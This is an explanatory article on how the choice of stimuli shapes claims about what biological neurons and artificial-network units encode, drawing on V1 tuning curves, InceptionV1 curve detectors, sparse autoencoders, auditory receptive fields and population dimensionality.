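# How the choice of stimuli shapes conclusions about what a network encodes

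## What it means to say that a unit encodes something

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often say that a neuron encodes something, such as the angle of an edge, a face, or the word "hair". The claim usually rests on a simple kind of experiment. A researcher picks a unit, which is anything whose response they can record, such as a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, or a direction in a network's activations. They show it a set of inputs (images, sounds, texts), called the stimulus set, and record how strongly it responds to each. For a biological neuron, the response is usually the number of electrical pulses, or spikes, in a fixed period. For an artificial neuron, it is the activation, a number that the network computes. The researcher then summarizes the responses in a curve, a picture, or a sentence.

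### A neuron and a tilted bar

The textbook case comes from V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. As Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) recount in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and found that many V1 neurons fired more or less depending on the edge's position and tilt. To measure the effect of tilt, a researcher places a bar in the patch of the visual field that the neuron responds to, counts the spikes, then turns the bar a few degrees and counts again. The researcher repeats each angle many times because the same bar rarely produces the same count twice. The average count plotted against the angle is a tuning curve, f(θ) = E[r | θ], which gives the expected response r for each value θ of the one property that the researcher varied.

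*Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) gives average values for a set of recorded V1 neurons. The tuning curve, which plots a neuron's average spike count against the angle of a bar, is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 22.2°. A neuron with these values fires 39 spikes on average at its best angle, about 26 when the bar is tilted 22° away from it, and about 10 at 45°. Far from the best angle, it still fires about 6 spikes, or 16% of the peak.

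The angle at the top of the curve is the neuron's preferred stimulus, meaning the input that drives the neuron most strongly among those that researchers tested or synthesized. The preferred stimulus therefore depends on which inputs they included. The curve is also ambiguous, as Kriegeskorte and Wei point out. A count of 26 fits a bar tilted 22° to the left and one tilted 22° to the right equally well, so nobody could read the angle off this neuron alone.

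### The same experiment on an artificial network

Researchers study artificial networks in much the same way, except that they can record every unit at once and the network does not tire. They run a large dataset through the model, collect the inputs that most strongly activate a given unit, and look for what those inputs share. For language models, this process is now largely automated. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the prominent method, in which a second language model reads the top examples and summarizes their common pattern. The paper also notes a weakness of this method: the pattern the examples share need not be what the unit represents.

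The images that most excite a unit can be a misleading guide to what it encodes. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examined neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. The neuron responds to curves at a particular angle, but many of the images that excite it most are photographs of clocks, and someone who looked only at those might well have called it a clock detector. The researchers traced which parts of each image were responsible and tested the neuron on artificial curves of varying angle and radius. Simple line drawings of a curve at the right angle drove its response as far as 24 standard deviations above average. Plotted against the curve's orientation, the response formed a bell-shaped bump very like that of a V1 neuron.

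This neuron was a fortunate choice, because many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it has to spread them across overlapping combinations of neurons. (A feature here is a property of the input, computed by the network, that a unit's activity tracks.) Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope of finding directions that each track one thing. An SAE is a second network trained to turn the first one's activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild h as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, weighted by z. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives some support for this hope. It reports SAE directions that match the known curve neurons, and others that respond to curves at angles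 no single neuron covered. Results elsewhere are mixed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which SAEs did no better than simple baselines at detecting or steering toward a concept chosen in advance, and argue that SAEs are really useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The literature tends to call the learned directions themselves "features", which is confusing, because an SAE direction is recorded and described like any other unit.

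### Three claims behind one word

"This unit encodes X" can mean at least three things. It can mean that X drives the unit more than anything else. It can mean that someone who saw only the unit's responses, over the whole range of inputs, could tell X from other things. Or it can mean that the rest of the network uses the unit as a signal of X. People easily switch between these meanings. All three may be true of the most clear-cut units, but each needs its own evidence.

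Saying that a unit encodes something can mean that this is what activates it most. The evidence then comes from a search, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that search. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested an artificial unit trained to detect goldfish. The highest activation from 10,000 random photographs was 30.67. The highest from the whole collection of more than 1.4 million was 40.55, for a picture of a goldfish. An image that an algorithm built up step by step, also using 10,000 presentations, reached 72.42. Each search therefore found a different "preferred stimulus", and the last result doesn't rule out an image that would activate the unit even more.

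**What its responses distinguish.** A neuron often carries more information about stimuli on the slopes of its tuning curve than about its preferred stimulus, because the curve is flat at its peak. For the average V1 neuron above, turning the bar 5° away from the best angle changes the expected count by less than one spike, whereas turning it another 5° when it is already 22° off changes the count by more than four. Fisher information is a standard measure of how finely a response resolves small changes. For spike counts with Poisson noise, it equals f′(θ)²/f(θ), where f(θ) is the expected count at angle θ, so it is zero at the peak.

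However, noise hides small differences in spike count, while a very high count still stands out. To weigh these two effects, Butts and Goldman computed how much each possible response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus, H[Θ] − H[Θ | r], and averaged this over the responses that a given stimulus tends to produce. In a model neuron with little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37° to either side of the peak. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was the peak itself. The average V1 neuron was noisy enough that its preferred angle was the best-encoded one. For a V1 neuron firing three times as much, the best-encoded angles were on the slopes, but only by a small margin.

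The evidence for this kind of claim therefore has to include the noise and the full range of responses, including weak ones, as well as an assumption about which inputs occur and how often. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that the mutual information between stimulus and response, the usual overall measure, cannot be computed without a probability for each stimulus. Changing those probabilities changes the mutual information, even if the neuron stays the same.

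Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 images drawn from across the curve neuron's range of activation. When the neuron fires strongly, the image reliably contains a curve. But it fires in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and the researchers estimate that most images labelled as curves make it fire weakly or not at all. They attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. When cases are weighted by how strongly the neuron fires, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. That seems enough to call it a curve detector, though the match with curves is less close than the top images suggest.

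Showing inputs and recording responses cannot establish what the rest of the network uses a unit for. In *Philosophy of the Spike*, Brette (2015) criticizes the long dispute over how neurons carry information for taking the standpoint of an outside observer, who checks what varies with the stimulus, when the relevant question is what has a causal role in neural activity. Answering the causal question requires silencing the unit or forcing it to be active, and seeing what changes downstream.

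Intervening on a unit is easy in language models, and the result quite often suggests a different meaning from the unit's top-activating examples. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that activates mainly on text about business and financial competition. Amplifying it shifts the model's output toward war. Together, these findings suggest that the unit encodes something like the "war" in "trade war" or "bidding war", but neither would have predicted the other. This does not seem to be an isolated case. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) takes the words that each SAE direction promotes when projected onto the model's vocabulary, and scores how far those words activate the direction (the input score) and how far amplifying the direction makes the model produce them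 (the output score). One direction associated with "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Another, associated with "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to 0. Across 100 sampled directions per layer in two models, few scored high on both. Early layers mostly held directions tied to the input, and late layers mostly held directions tied to the output.

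It is harder to establish what a signal encodes in a brain than in an artificial network. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity in two visual areas while monkeys judged moving dots or simple patterns. Activity in two frequency bands predicted the monkeys' choices about equally well, and slightly better than chance, which is 0.5 on the measure they used. They then injected a drug that stopped the local neurons from firing. In the higher band, the prediction fell from 0.521 to 0.501, as it should if the local neurons had been contributing to the decision. In the lower band, it barely changed, from 0.526 to 0.521. The lower-band signal still predicted choices with the local neurons silent, so it can't have been driving the choice from there.

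An intervention that seems to have no effect can also mislead. Neurons in a parietal area called LIP closely track a monkey's evolving decision, yet two studies that silenced the area found little or no effect on behaviour. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and analysed the first hundred trials separately. All four monkeys made fewer choices toward the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. In most sessions this bias then faded over a few hundred trials while the neurons stayed silent, presumably because other areas compensated. An experimenter who averaged over the whole session could easily have concluded that the area had no effect on the monkeys' choices.

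### What a method is able to find

Every conclusion about a unit depends on which inputs researchers chose to show it, because they can't test every possible input. Even if each pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible images of 64 by 64 pixels, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Xiao and Kreiman treat 10,000 presentations as a realistic limit for one experiment on a neuron. Researchers can run millions of inputs through an artificial network, which gives a better sample but still covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

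A claim about what a unit encodes depends just as much on which answers the method could have returned. A method's hypothesis space is the set of answers it can return, whatever the data turn out to be. For example, a study that shows a neuron a straight bar at 18 angles, 10° apart, can only return one of 18 preferred angles or report no clear preference. Cammarata and colleagues found that a curve neuron in InceptionV1 also responds partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. If the study tested this neuron, it would report a preferred angle. That angle would be accurate, and another laboratory could replicate it, but the study could not identify the neuron as a curve detector because its stimuli included no curves.

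Testing more stimulus properties allows a more detailed description of a unit, but the description is still limited to those properties. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of networks fitted to recordings from mouse V1, tests artificial units with a fixed grid of striped patterns that vary in orientation, phase, stripe width and contrast. The results can describe a unit in far more detail than a single preferred angle can, but only in terms of its responses to stripes. *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) treats a classic tuning curve as one slice through a landscape with many more dimensions. An accurate slice can still be far from the landscape's peak, where the unit responds most strongly.

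Verbal descriptions have a hypothesis space too, though its limits are harder to see. It consists of the sentences a person or language model would think to write after looking at the examples provided. Some units may track something that has no short description in ordinary words. One candidate is the non-robust features of image classifiers, which tiny, chosen changes to an image can disrupt. The method will still return a sentence for such a unit, even though no short sentence can accurately describe what the unit tracks.

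Even the choice of unit involves assumptions. An SAE finds single directions because that is what it is built to find. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that any such decomposition is a hypothesis about how the activations arose, and tries another, in which a concept can occupy a small block of directions with its own geometry. On artificial data built from known shapes, the paper's block methods recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each component, against about 53% for a standard SAE. That test favours the block methods because the data followed the model they assume, but they also described the activations of a real vision network more compactly. In InceptionV1, where earlier work had found separate curve detectors, each with its own preferred orientation, the paper found one continuous curve variable that all of those neurons read from. A method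 that looks only for single directions could not have found this, however many images it was given.

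## How the stimulus set changes a measured tuning curve

A tuning curve plots a unit's average response against one property of the stimulus, such as the tilt of a bar. The bar also has a length, a brightness and a position, and the values these take during the experiment affect the average. If the unit adds up a separate contribution from each property, and the properties vary independently, the other properties only move the whole curve up or down. If the properties interact in their effect on the response, two laboratories that use different values of the other properties can measure quite different curves from the same unit, even if neither makes a mistake.

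### The best straight-line summary

The effect is easiest to see in the simplest summary of a response, a weighted sum. Describe each stimulus by a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the brightness of each pixel, and write f(x) for the unit's average response to it. A linear summary predicts the response as b + w·x, with one weight for each property. The best weights minimize the mean squared error, E_p[(f(x) − b − w·x)²], where p is the stimulus distribution, meaning how often each stimulus occurs in the experiment. Setting the derivatives with respect to b and w to zero gives

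w = Cov_p(x)⁻¹ Cov_p(x, f).

Cov_p(x, f) measures how the response varies with each property. The matrix Cov_p(x) measures how the properties vary with each other, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for this. Without the correction, a property that doesn't affect the response could get a large weight just because it is correlated with one that does.

If the unit is linear, so that f(x) = a·x + c, then Cov_p(x, f) = Cov_p(x)a, the two matrices cancel, and w = a. Any stimulus set then gives the same weights, whatever its distribution p, as long as it varies the properties separately enough for the inverse to exist. When f is nonlinear, the matrices don't cancel in this way. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state in *Models as Approximations I* that, for a given average response f, the best weights depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if f is nonlinear. Two studies that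 fit the same model to the same kind of response can therefore get different weights without contradicting each other.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because each study converges on the answer for its own stimulus set. When the stimuli are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, w equals E_p[∇f], the slope of f averaged over the stimulus set. The choice of stimuli therefore matters a great deal when f is curved, but not when f is linear, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere.

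Buja and colleagues also point out that the fitted line varies from sample to sample even if the response contains no noise. With f(x) = x², a line through the responses at 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, and a line through those at 1 and 2 has a slope of 3. Replacing the line with a more flexible curve may not solve the problem. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to other kinds of regression. If the chosen form cannot match f exactly, its best-fitting parameters depend on where the inputs fall.

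### One unit, four tuning curves

For a unit that multiplies two stimulus properties, f = x₁x₂, the measured tuning curve for x₁ depends on how the researcher chooses the values of x₂. Here x₁ and x₂ are each property's deviation from a middle value, so they can be negative, and f is the response relative to the unit's resting level.

| Stimulus set | Tuning curve for x₁ | Slope of the best straight line |
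|---|---|---|
| x₂ fixed at +1 | rising line | +1 |
| x₂ fixed at −1 | falling line | −1 |
| x₁ and x₂ independent, each symmetric about zero | flat | 0 |
| x₂ always equal to x₁, symmetric about zero | U-shaped, x₁² | 0 |

All four rows describe the same unit and follow from one expression. The average response at a given x₁ is x₁ · E_p[x₂ | x₁], which is x₁ times the average x₂ among the stimuli with that x₁.

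The flat curve is probably the most troublesome result. It comes from what looks like the most careful design, in which the researcher varies every property randomly and independently. The unit responds strongly throughout, but its responses cancel in the average, so a researcher who screens units by their tuning to single properties would discard it as unresponsive.

In the auditory system, a neuron's sensitivity to one element of a sound seems to depend on the rest of the sound, although the standard linear model assumes that it doesn't. *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses* identifies this independence as the model's crucial assumption, and notes that linear predictions capture less than half of the reliable variation in primary auditory cortex's responses to complex sounds.

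A stimulus set can also make a unit look sensitive to a property that doesn't affect it. Researchers often try to prevent this by using stimuli whose properties are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated properties can still be dependent. Suppose a unit's response is f = x₁², and the three stimuli have (x₁, x₂) values of (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1). The two properties are uncorrelated across this set. The responses are 1, 0 and 1, and the best linear fit is 2/3 + x₂/3. This fit reproduces all three responses exactly, but it gives x₁ no weight and x₂ a positive weight, even though only x₁ affects the unit.

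Making the stimulus properties independent prevents this error. If x₂ varies independently of everything the unit responds to, then Cov_p(x₂, f) is zero, and so is the weight of x₂. But a property that the unit does respond to can also get a weight of zero. The multiplying unit responds to both of its properties, and both get a weight of zero when the stimuli are independent and symmetric. A linear summary from fully independent stimuli therefore gives nonzero weight only to properties that the unit responds to, but it may miss some of them.

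These effects are hard to check on a real neuron because its true receptive field is unknown. *Capturing contextual effects in spectrotemporal receptive fields* uses simulated networks of spiking neurons whose true receptive fields the researchers set. They then estimated those fields in the usual way from the neurons' responses to sounds. The estimates were particularly poor for inhibitory regions, the parts of a sound that lower a neuron's firing. With sparse sounds, the estimates understated the inhibition, and with dense sounds they included inhibitory regions that the neurons did not have.

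### What a narrow range hides

The range of the stimulus set affects the measured tuning curve even when only one property varies. Suppose a unit has the bell-shaped tuning curve exp(−x²/2), which peaks at 1 when x is 0. A researcher who tests it only at −3, −2 and −1 measures 0.01, 0.14 and 0.61. A straight line accounts for 90% of the variance in these responses, so the researcher would naturally conclude that the response keeps increasing with x. Someone who tested the same unit at 1, 2 and 3 would conclude the opposite, and someone who stayed between −0.3 and 0.3 would see almost no tuning, since the response there never falls below 0.95.

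A model can fit the data well and still be wrong. Buja and colleagues observe that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range, because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The quality of the fit applies only to the stimuli used, and extending the curve beyond them is a guess. If the stimuli vary in only one property, a reader can at least see on the plot where the guess begins. With hundreds of properties, such as pixels, a stimulus set can cover the full range of each one and still leave most of their combinations untested. The difference between ramps and bells matters in practice because recordings from monkeys have produced both.

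### The same neurons, tested with two sets of sounds

Hearing research provides some of the clearest evidence, because it has long used the linear summary described above. A researcher converts each sound into a spectrogram, which gives the energy at each frequency over time, and then fits one weight for each combination of frequency and delay so that the weighted sum predicts the neuron's firing rate. The resulting map of weights is the spectrotemporal receptive field, or STRF. For instance, a positive weight at 6 kHz and 20 milliseconds means that the neuron tends to fire more about 20 milliseconds after energy arrives at 6 kHz.

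If neurons were linear, their STRFs would be the same for any reasonably varied set of sounds. Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012), in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, tested this on 92 cells in the primary auditory cortex of anaesthetized guinea pigs. For each cell, they played nine recordings of guinea-pig calls and nine artificial "ripple" sounds, whose energy rises and falls smoothly across time and frequency. Each sound lasted about two seconds and was played 20 times. The two sets had similar average power, covered similar frequencies, and fluctuated in energy at similar speeds.

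Both sets gave a usable STRF for 42 cells, but the average correlation between the two maps was only 0.15, where 1 would mean an identical shape. In 19 of these cells, the frequency and delay that excited the cell most in the ripple map had no significant excitatory weight in the call map. The ripple maps, unlike the call maps, agreed with the cells' pure-tone tuning curves about which frequency was best. A researcher who compared only the two artificial measurements, ripples and pure tones, would therefore have found agreement but learned little about how the cells respond to guinea pig calls.

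Two noisy estimates of the same map will also differ. To measure this baseline, Laudanski and colleagues simulated 42 linear cells with similar tuning and average firing rates, generated random spikes from them, and ran the same analysis. The simulated cells' two maps had an average correlation of 0.62, so noise and the estimation method explain much of the mismatch, but far from all of it.

The maps also did worse when the researchers used them outside their own stimulus set. An STRF fitted to calls predicted the response to a new call with an average correlation of 0.30, against 0.12 for one fitted to ripples. For responses to ripples, the ripple map reached 0.17 and the call map 0.08. Even 0.30 is low, and unreliable neurons are not the main reason, because the average responses from two halves of the trials had a correlation of about 0.55. The researchers also tested whether rapid bursts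 of spikes were distorting the maps, but when they left the bursts out, the correlation between the two maps fell to 0.10.

Some changes of stimulus make little difference. *Stimulus-invariant processing and spectrotemporal reverse correlation in primary auditory cortex* finds very similar STRFs in ferrets from several kinds of artificial sound, and treats the STRF as a robust description of the cell. This is largely consistent with tuning that depends on the stimulus set. If a linear fit averages the slope of f over the set, then sets that cover similar parts of stimulus space should give similar averages. The agreement is good evidence that the STRF holds across artificial sounds, but it can't show that the same STRF would hold for calls or speech, which have structure that those sounds lack.

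Vision shows a similar pattern. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* compares the responses of cells in the marmoset retina to white noise, a random, unstructured flicker, and to naturalistic movies. Unlike purely linear models, the models used here passed the weighted sum through a curve before predicting the firing rate. Even so, models with filters fitted to one kind of stimulus predicted responses to the other less accurately than models fitted to that other kind. Under natural movies, OFF midget cells had larger receptive fields, while those of parasol cells stayed about the same size. All the cell types also had stronger surrounds, the outer zone where light has the opposite effect to light in the centre.

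### Did the summary change, or the neuron?

The explanation so far has assumed that f stays fixed and only the summary changes. But neurons adapt, so f itself may depend on p. A cell might process sounds or images differently after being exposed to a certain kind of stimulus for some time. The marmoset study interprets its results as a sign that spatial processing adapts to the statistics of the stimuli.

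Zhao and Zhaoping (2011), in *Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics*, offer a theory of why neurons should do this. It starts from the principle of efficient coding, according to which sensory neurons transmit as much information as they can for a given amount of neural activity. The best way to do so depends on the input. When the signal is strong, neighbouring inputs largely repeat each other, so neurons should transmit the differences between them, which requires an excitatory centre with inhibition around it. When the signal is weak, those differences are mostly noise, so neurons should average neighbouring inputs together. The theory therefore predicts that STRFs should lose their inhibitory flanks and become smoothing filters as sounds get quieter, which broadly matches what physiologists have seen. It also predicts that STRFs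 should change when correlations in the sounds extend further across time or frequency.

Both accounts predict a changed receptive field, so finding one cannot by itself decide between them. The simulation by Laudanski and colleagues doesn't decide between them either, because its cells were linear. The comparison rules out a linear neuron with noisy spikes but leaves open both a fixed nonlinear neuron and one that adapts. Laudanski and colleagues favour nonlinearity as the explanation.

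A researcher can test between the two accounts by placing the same short test stimulus in two different backgrounds. If the neuron has a fixed f with a short memory, its response should be the same in both backgrounds once the test stimulus has lasted longer than that memory. The two accounts also predict different timing when the stimulus set switches. Adaptation takes time to develop, whereas a change that comes only from the fitting is complete as soon as the new stimuli begin. The researcher can also fit one fixed nonlinear model to all the data, simulate its responses to each stimulus set, and compute a receptive field from each set of responses. If the model reproduces the observed change, there is no need to assume that the neuron changed. Matching the stimulus sets helps narrow down what a neuron could be adapting to. *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells*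 (Almasi, Meffin and colleagues, 2020) used white noise and natural scenes with the same overall contrast to study cells in cat V1, so adaptation to overall contrast could not explain a difference between the two.

The distinction between the accounts is not perfectly sharp. Some synapses weaken with constant use and recover during silence. One researcher might call this adaptation and another a fixed function of the last second of sound, depending mostly on how much of the stimulus history each includes in x.

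Direct tests of adaptation have found real but fairly limited effects. *Contrast Gain Control in Auditory Cortex* used sequences of random chords with the same average loudness and three different degrees of contrast. The STRFs fitted at each contrast were similar, so adaptation mostly changed the gain, or how steeply the firing rate rises with the filtered sound. In the retina, efficient coding predicts stronger surrounds when neighbouring points of an image are correlated. *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* tested this by adding correlations to white noise, and found only a subtle strengthening, which was marginally significant when the correlations were purely spatial. Adaptation of that size would probably not account for maps as different as those of the guinea-pig cells, though a comparison across species and senses can't settle the matter.

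This dispute doesn't arise for most artificial networks, because their weights stay fixed after training. An image classifier gives the same activation to the same image whatever it processed before. If a unit's tuning curve changes with the stimulus set, the change must be in how the curve summarizes the unit's responses, not in the unit itself.

### How many dimensions a population appears to have

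The stimulus set also limits what researchers can conclude about a population of units. Researchers often ask about a population's dimensionality, roughly the number of independent patterns in which its activity varies. If 500 neurons always rise and fall together, the population has one dimension. Dimensionality is usually measured with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the activity along its principal directions. The ratio equals 3 when three directions share all the variance equally, and it approaches 1 as the variance concentrates in one direction.

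Measured dimensionality is generally far below the number of recorded neurons, partly because the number of stimuli limits it mathematically, regardless of how the brain works. If the average responses of N units to K stimuli are arranged in a table with N rows and K columns, and each unit's mean is subtracted, the table contains at most K − 1 independent patterns, however large N is. With one average response per unit for each of eight stimuli, a researcher can find at most seven dimensions, even in a population of a million units.

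Smooth tuning further limits the number of dimensions in the population's responses. If each unit responds to movement direction θ as aᵢ + bᵢ cos(θ − φᵢ), where φᵢ is its preferred direction, then expanding the cosine gives aᵢ + (bᵢ cos φᵢ) cos θ + (bᵢ sin φᵢ) sin θ. Apart from the constant aᵢ, every unit's tuning curve is a mixture of cos θ and sin θ, so the population's responses vary along two dimensions no matter how many units or directions the researcher adds.

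In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), Gao and Ganguli develop a theory of this limit based on a quantity they call neuronal task complexity. They argue that in many kinds of experiments the activity is low-dimensional because the task is simple, and report that this holds for recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions. In such cases, recording from more neurons will not produce richer data unless the task also becomes more complex. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Ganguli says that dimensionality also depends on how the brain encodes the task.

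The number of dimensions researchers report also depends on which kind they count. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) distinguishes intrinsic dimensionality, the number of variables needed to specify the population's state, from embedding dimensionality, the number of linear directions that the activity occupies. When an experimenter rotates a bar, only one variable changes, so the responses of a V1 population trace out a single closed loop, which has an intrinsic dimensionality of one. But because V1 tuning curves are fairly narrow, the loop occupies many linear directions, so its embedding dimensionality is much higher.

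*Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, by Manley, Demas and colleagues, reports that dimensionality keeps growing with the number of neurons recorded. This need not conflict with Gao and Ganguli's low ceiling, which comes from the variety of the task, because activity from moment to moment can also reflect whatever else the animal is seeing, doing or attending to.

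The length of a recording also limits how many dimensions it can reveal. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, note that cortical activity often stays correlated with itself for about 100 milliseconds, while a reach lasts about one second, which leaves time for roughly ten independent snapshots. Each snapshot can add at most one dimension, so even unrelated neurons would show only about ten. The team calculated the dimensionality expected from a randomly wired network under the same conditions and found it consistent with recordings from monkey motor cortex. Low dimensionality is therefore weak evidence of special wiring, though the match is not strong evidence of random wiring either, since at these durations the prediction barely depends on many of the network's parameters. Zhao and colleagues suggest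 recording under many more behavioural contexts instead. They calculate how fast the dimensionality of the average responses should grow with each added context in a random network, which gives experimenters a baseline for detecting real organization.

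## Hand-picked stimuli in the study of vision

For several decades, experimenters chose stimuli for visual neurons by hand. They listened to a cell's spikes over a loudspeaker, tried what they had in the laboratory, and followed up whatever made the cell fire. Some of the best-known cell types are named after the stimulus that made them fire, so it matters how experimenters came to try that stimulus.

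### From spots to bars and gratings

In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cat's visual cortex while projecting small light and dark spots onto its retina. They chose spots because Stephen Kuffler had used them successfully in the retina, where light in a small central patch excites many cells and light around that patch suppresses them. Spots had very little effect on cells in the cortex. Hubel later recalled that they had spent hours on one cell when it began to fire as they slid a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to a faint line of shadow cast by the edge of the glass, not to the black dot on the slide. It fired when the line had a particular tilt and swept across one small part of the retina. If the projector had hidden the edge of the slide, they might well have concluded that the cell was unresponsive.

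Bars and edges then became standard stimuli, and Hubel and Wiesel sorted V1 neurons into two types. A simple cell has a receptive field (the patch of the visual field where stimuli affect it) that divides into excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within each region, the two kinds of region oppose each other, and a map of the regions predicts how the cell will respond to other shapes. A cell that fails any part of this definition is complex. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) points out that if the definition is applied strictly, no simple cell can respond in a way its map fails to predict, because researchers would have to reclassify any cell that did as complex.

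Many laboratories later switched to gratings, patterns of stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. Any image is a sum of gratings that differ in stripe width, tilt and position, so if a neuron just adds up its inputs, its responses to single gratings determine its response to every image. V1 neurons don't simply add up their inputs. For instance, a pattern that evokes no response on its own can suppress a cell's response to its preferred grating. An experimenter who shows patterns one at a time would conclude that this pattern has no effect on the cell.

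Complex cells show how a method can also miss a response that is plainly there. They respond to light bars and dark bars alike, and the standard "energy model" describes them as

r = (k₁·s)² + (k₂·s)²,

where s is the image and k₁ and k₂ are two striped patches, a quarter of a cycle apart. Replacing the image with its negative leaves r unchanged. Suppose a researcher shows random noise and averages the images that came just before each spike, which works well for simple cells. For a complex cell, the light and dark patterns cancel and the average is close to blank. Analysing the covariance of those images instead of their average solves this, and in most complex cells of the cat it recovers two patches like k₁ and k₂. Carandini and colleagues concede that the agreement is not entirely surprising, since a covariance analysis is ideally suited to finding sums of squares. In monkeys, the same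 analysis turned up additional patterns, some of them suppressive, that the energy model doesn't include.

### A hand, a water bottle and the reduction method

In the late 1960s, Charles Gross and colleagues were recording from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT), an area late in the visual pathway that is important for recognizing objects. One cell had not responded to any of their light stimuli, but it fired vigorously when somebody happened to wave a hand at the screen. They spent the next twelve hours testing paper cut-outs on it. They reported in 1972 that no simple physical property ranked the cut-outs in the same order as the cell's responses. The most effective shapes were those that looked to the experimenters most like the shadow of a monkey's hand.

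That was good evidence of selectivity for something more complicated than an edge. But the cut-outs included only shapes that somebody had thought to make, and the search started from a hand because people tend to wave their hands at a screen.

In the early 1990s, Keiji Tanaka and colleagues turned this kind of search into a procedure, usually called the reduction method. They first showed an IT cell a large collection of objects, including models of animals and plants, and noted which ones made it fire. They then showed images of those objects on a screen and chose the one that produced the strongest response. Next, they simplified the image step by step, for example by removing its texture, replacing a part with a plain oval, or deleting a part. If the response stayed as strong, they kept the simpler image and continued. If it fell, they went back and tried simplifying something else. When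 every further simplification lowered the response, they took what was left to be the feature needed to activate the cell. In one case, they reduced a picture of a water bottle to an upright ellipse with a projection pointing down.

The method showed that many IT cells respond to shapes more complex than a bar but simpler than a whole object, which gratings would never have revealed. But its results depend heavily on the starting object. If a cell responds equally well to a star-shaped outline and to a patch of fine dots, a researcher who starts with a starfish will reduce it to the outline, while one who starts with a strawberry will reduce it to the dots. Both will correctly report that any further simplification lowers the response, but neither will learn about the other feature.

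The procedure also mostly removes features from the starting object. If the best object in the collection evokes 40 spikes per second and some untested image would evoke 100, simplifying the object is unlikely to lead to that image. Later researchers used an algorithm to build images based on the cell's responses, which removes the need for a well-chosen starting object.

### How much of V1 did anyone understand?

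By 2005, work with bars, gratings and noise had produced a widely accepted model of V1. A cell filters the image through one or two striped patches, passes the result through a curve, and scales it by the activity of its neighbours. That year, in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, Bruno Olshausen and David Field concluded that this model left as much as 85% of what V1 does unexplained, and identified five problems.

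**Biased sampling.** An experimenter lowering an electrode tends to stop at a cell that fires a lot. Estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that cortical neurons average only about one spike per second, yet many cells in published studies fire much faster than that even without a stimulus. Suppose firing rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 spike per second. An experimenter who notices only cells above that rate will miss 63% of them, and the rest will average 2 spikes per second. In the slides for his talk *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimates that researchers miss 50–60% of V1 neurons because of low firing rates, 5–10% because their spikes are too small to pick up, and 5–10% because they don't respond to the stimuli. Allowing for overlap, he estimates that researchers have adequately sampled 40% of V1 neurons, a figure he calls generous.

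Experimenters chose spots, gratings and noise because these stimuli suit linear systems, or because they matched existing ideas about what neurons should respond to. V1 neurons are nonlinear, so their responses to these stimuli may not predict their responses to natural scenes. Any choice of stimuli requires some assumption about which images matter. Olshausen and Field assume that the nonlinearities relevant to vision are most likely to appear when an animal views scenes like those in its normal environment.

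**Biased theories.** Researchers have an incentive to tell a tidy story, so they tend to publish the data a theory explains and leave out the data it explains poorly. Olshausen and Field give the example of the division into simple and complex cells, which could partly result from how researchers tested and classified the neurons. Other researchers have described cells along a continuum between the two types.

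**Interdependence and context.** Most of the variation in a V1 neuron's response, perhaps 60–80% in the layer that receives input from the eyes, depends on other V1 neurons or on inputs other than those relayed from the eyes. The response to a stimulus therefore depends heavily on what surrounds it. In an experiment by Knierim and Van Essen, included in Olshausen's slides, a textured surround reduced the responses of 122 cells by an average of 34%. There are far too many possible surrounds to test one at a time.

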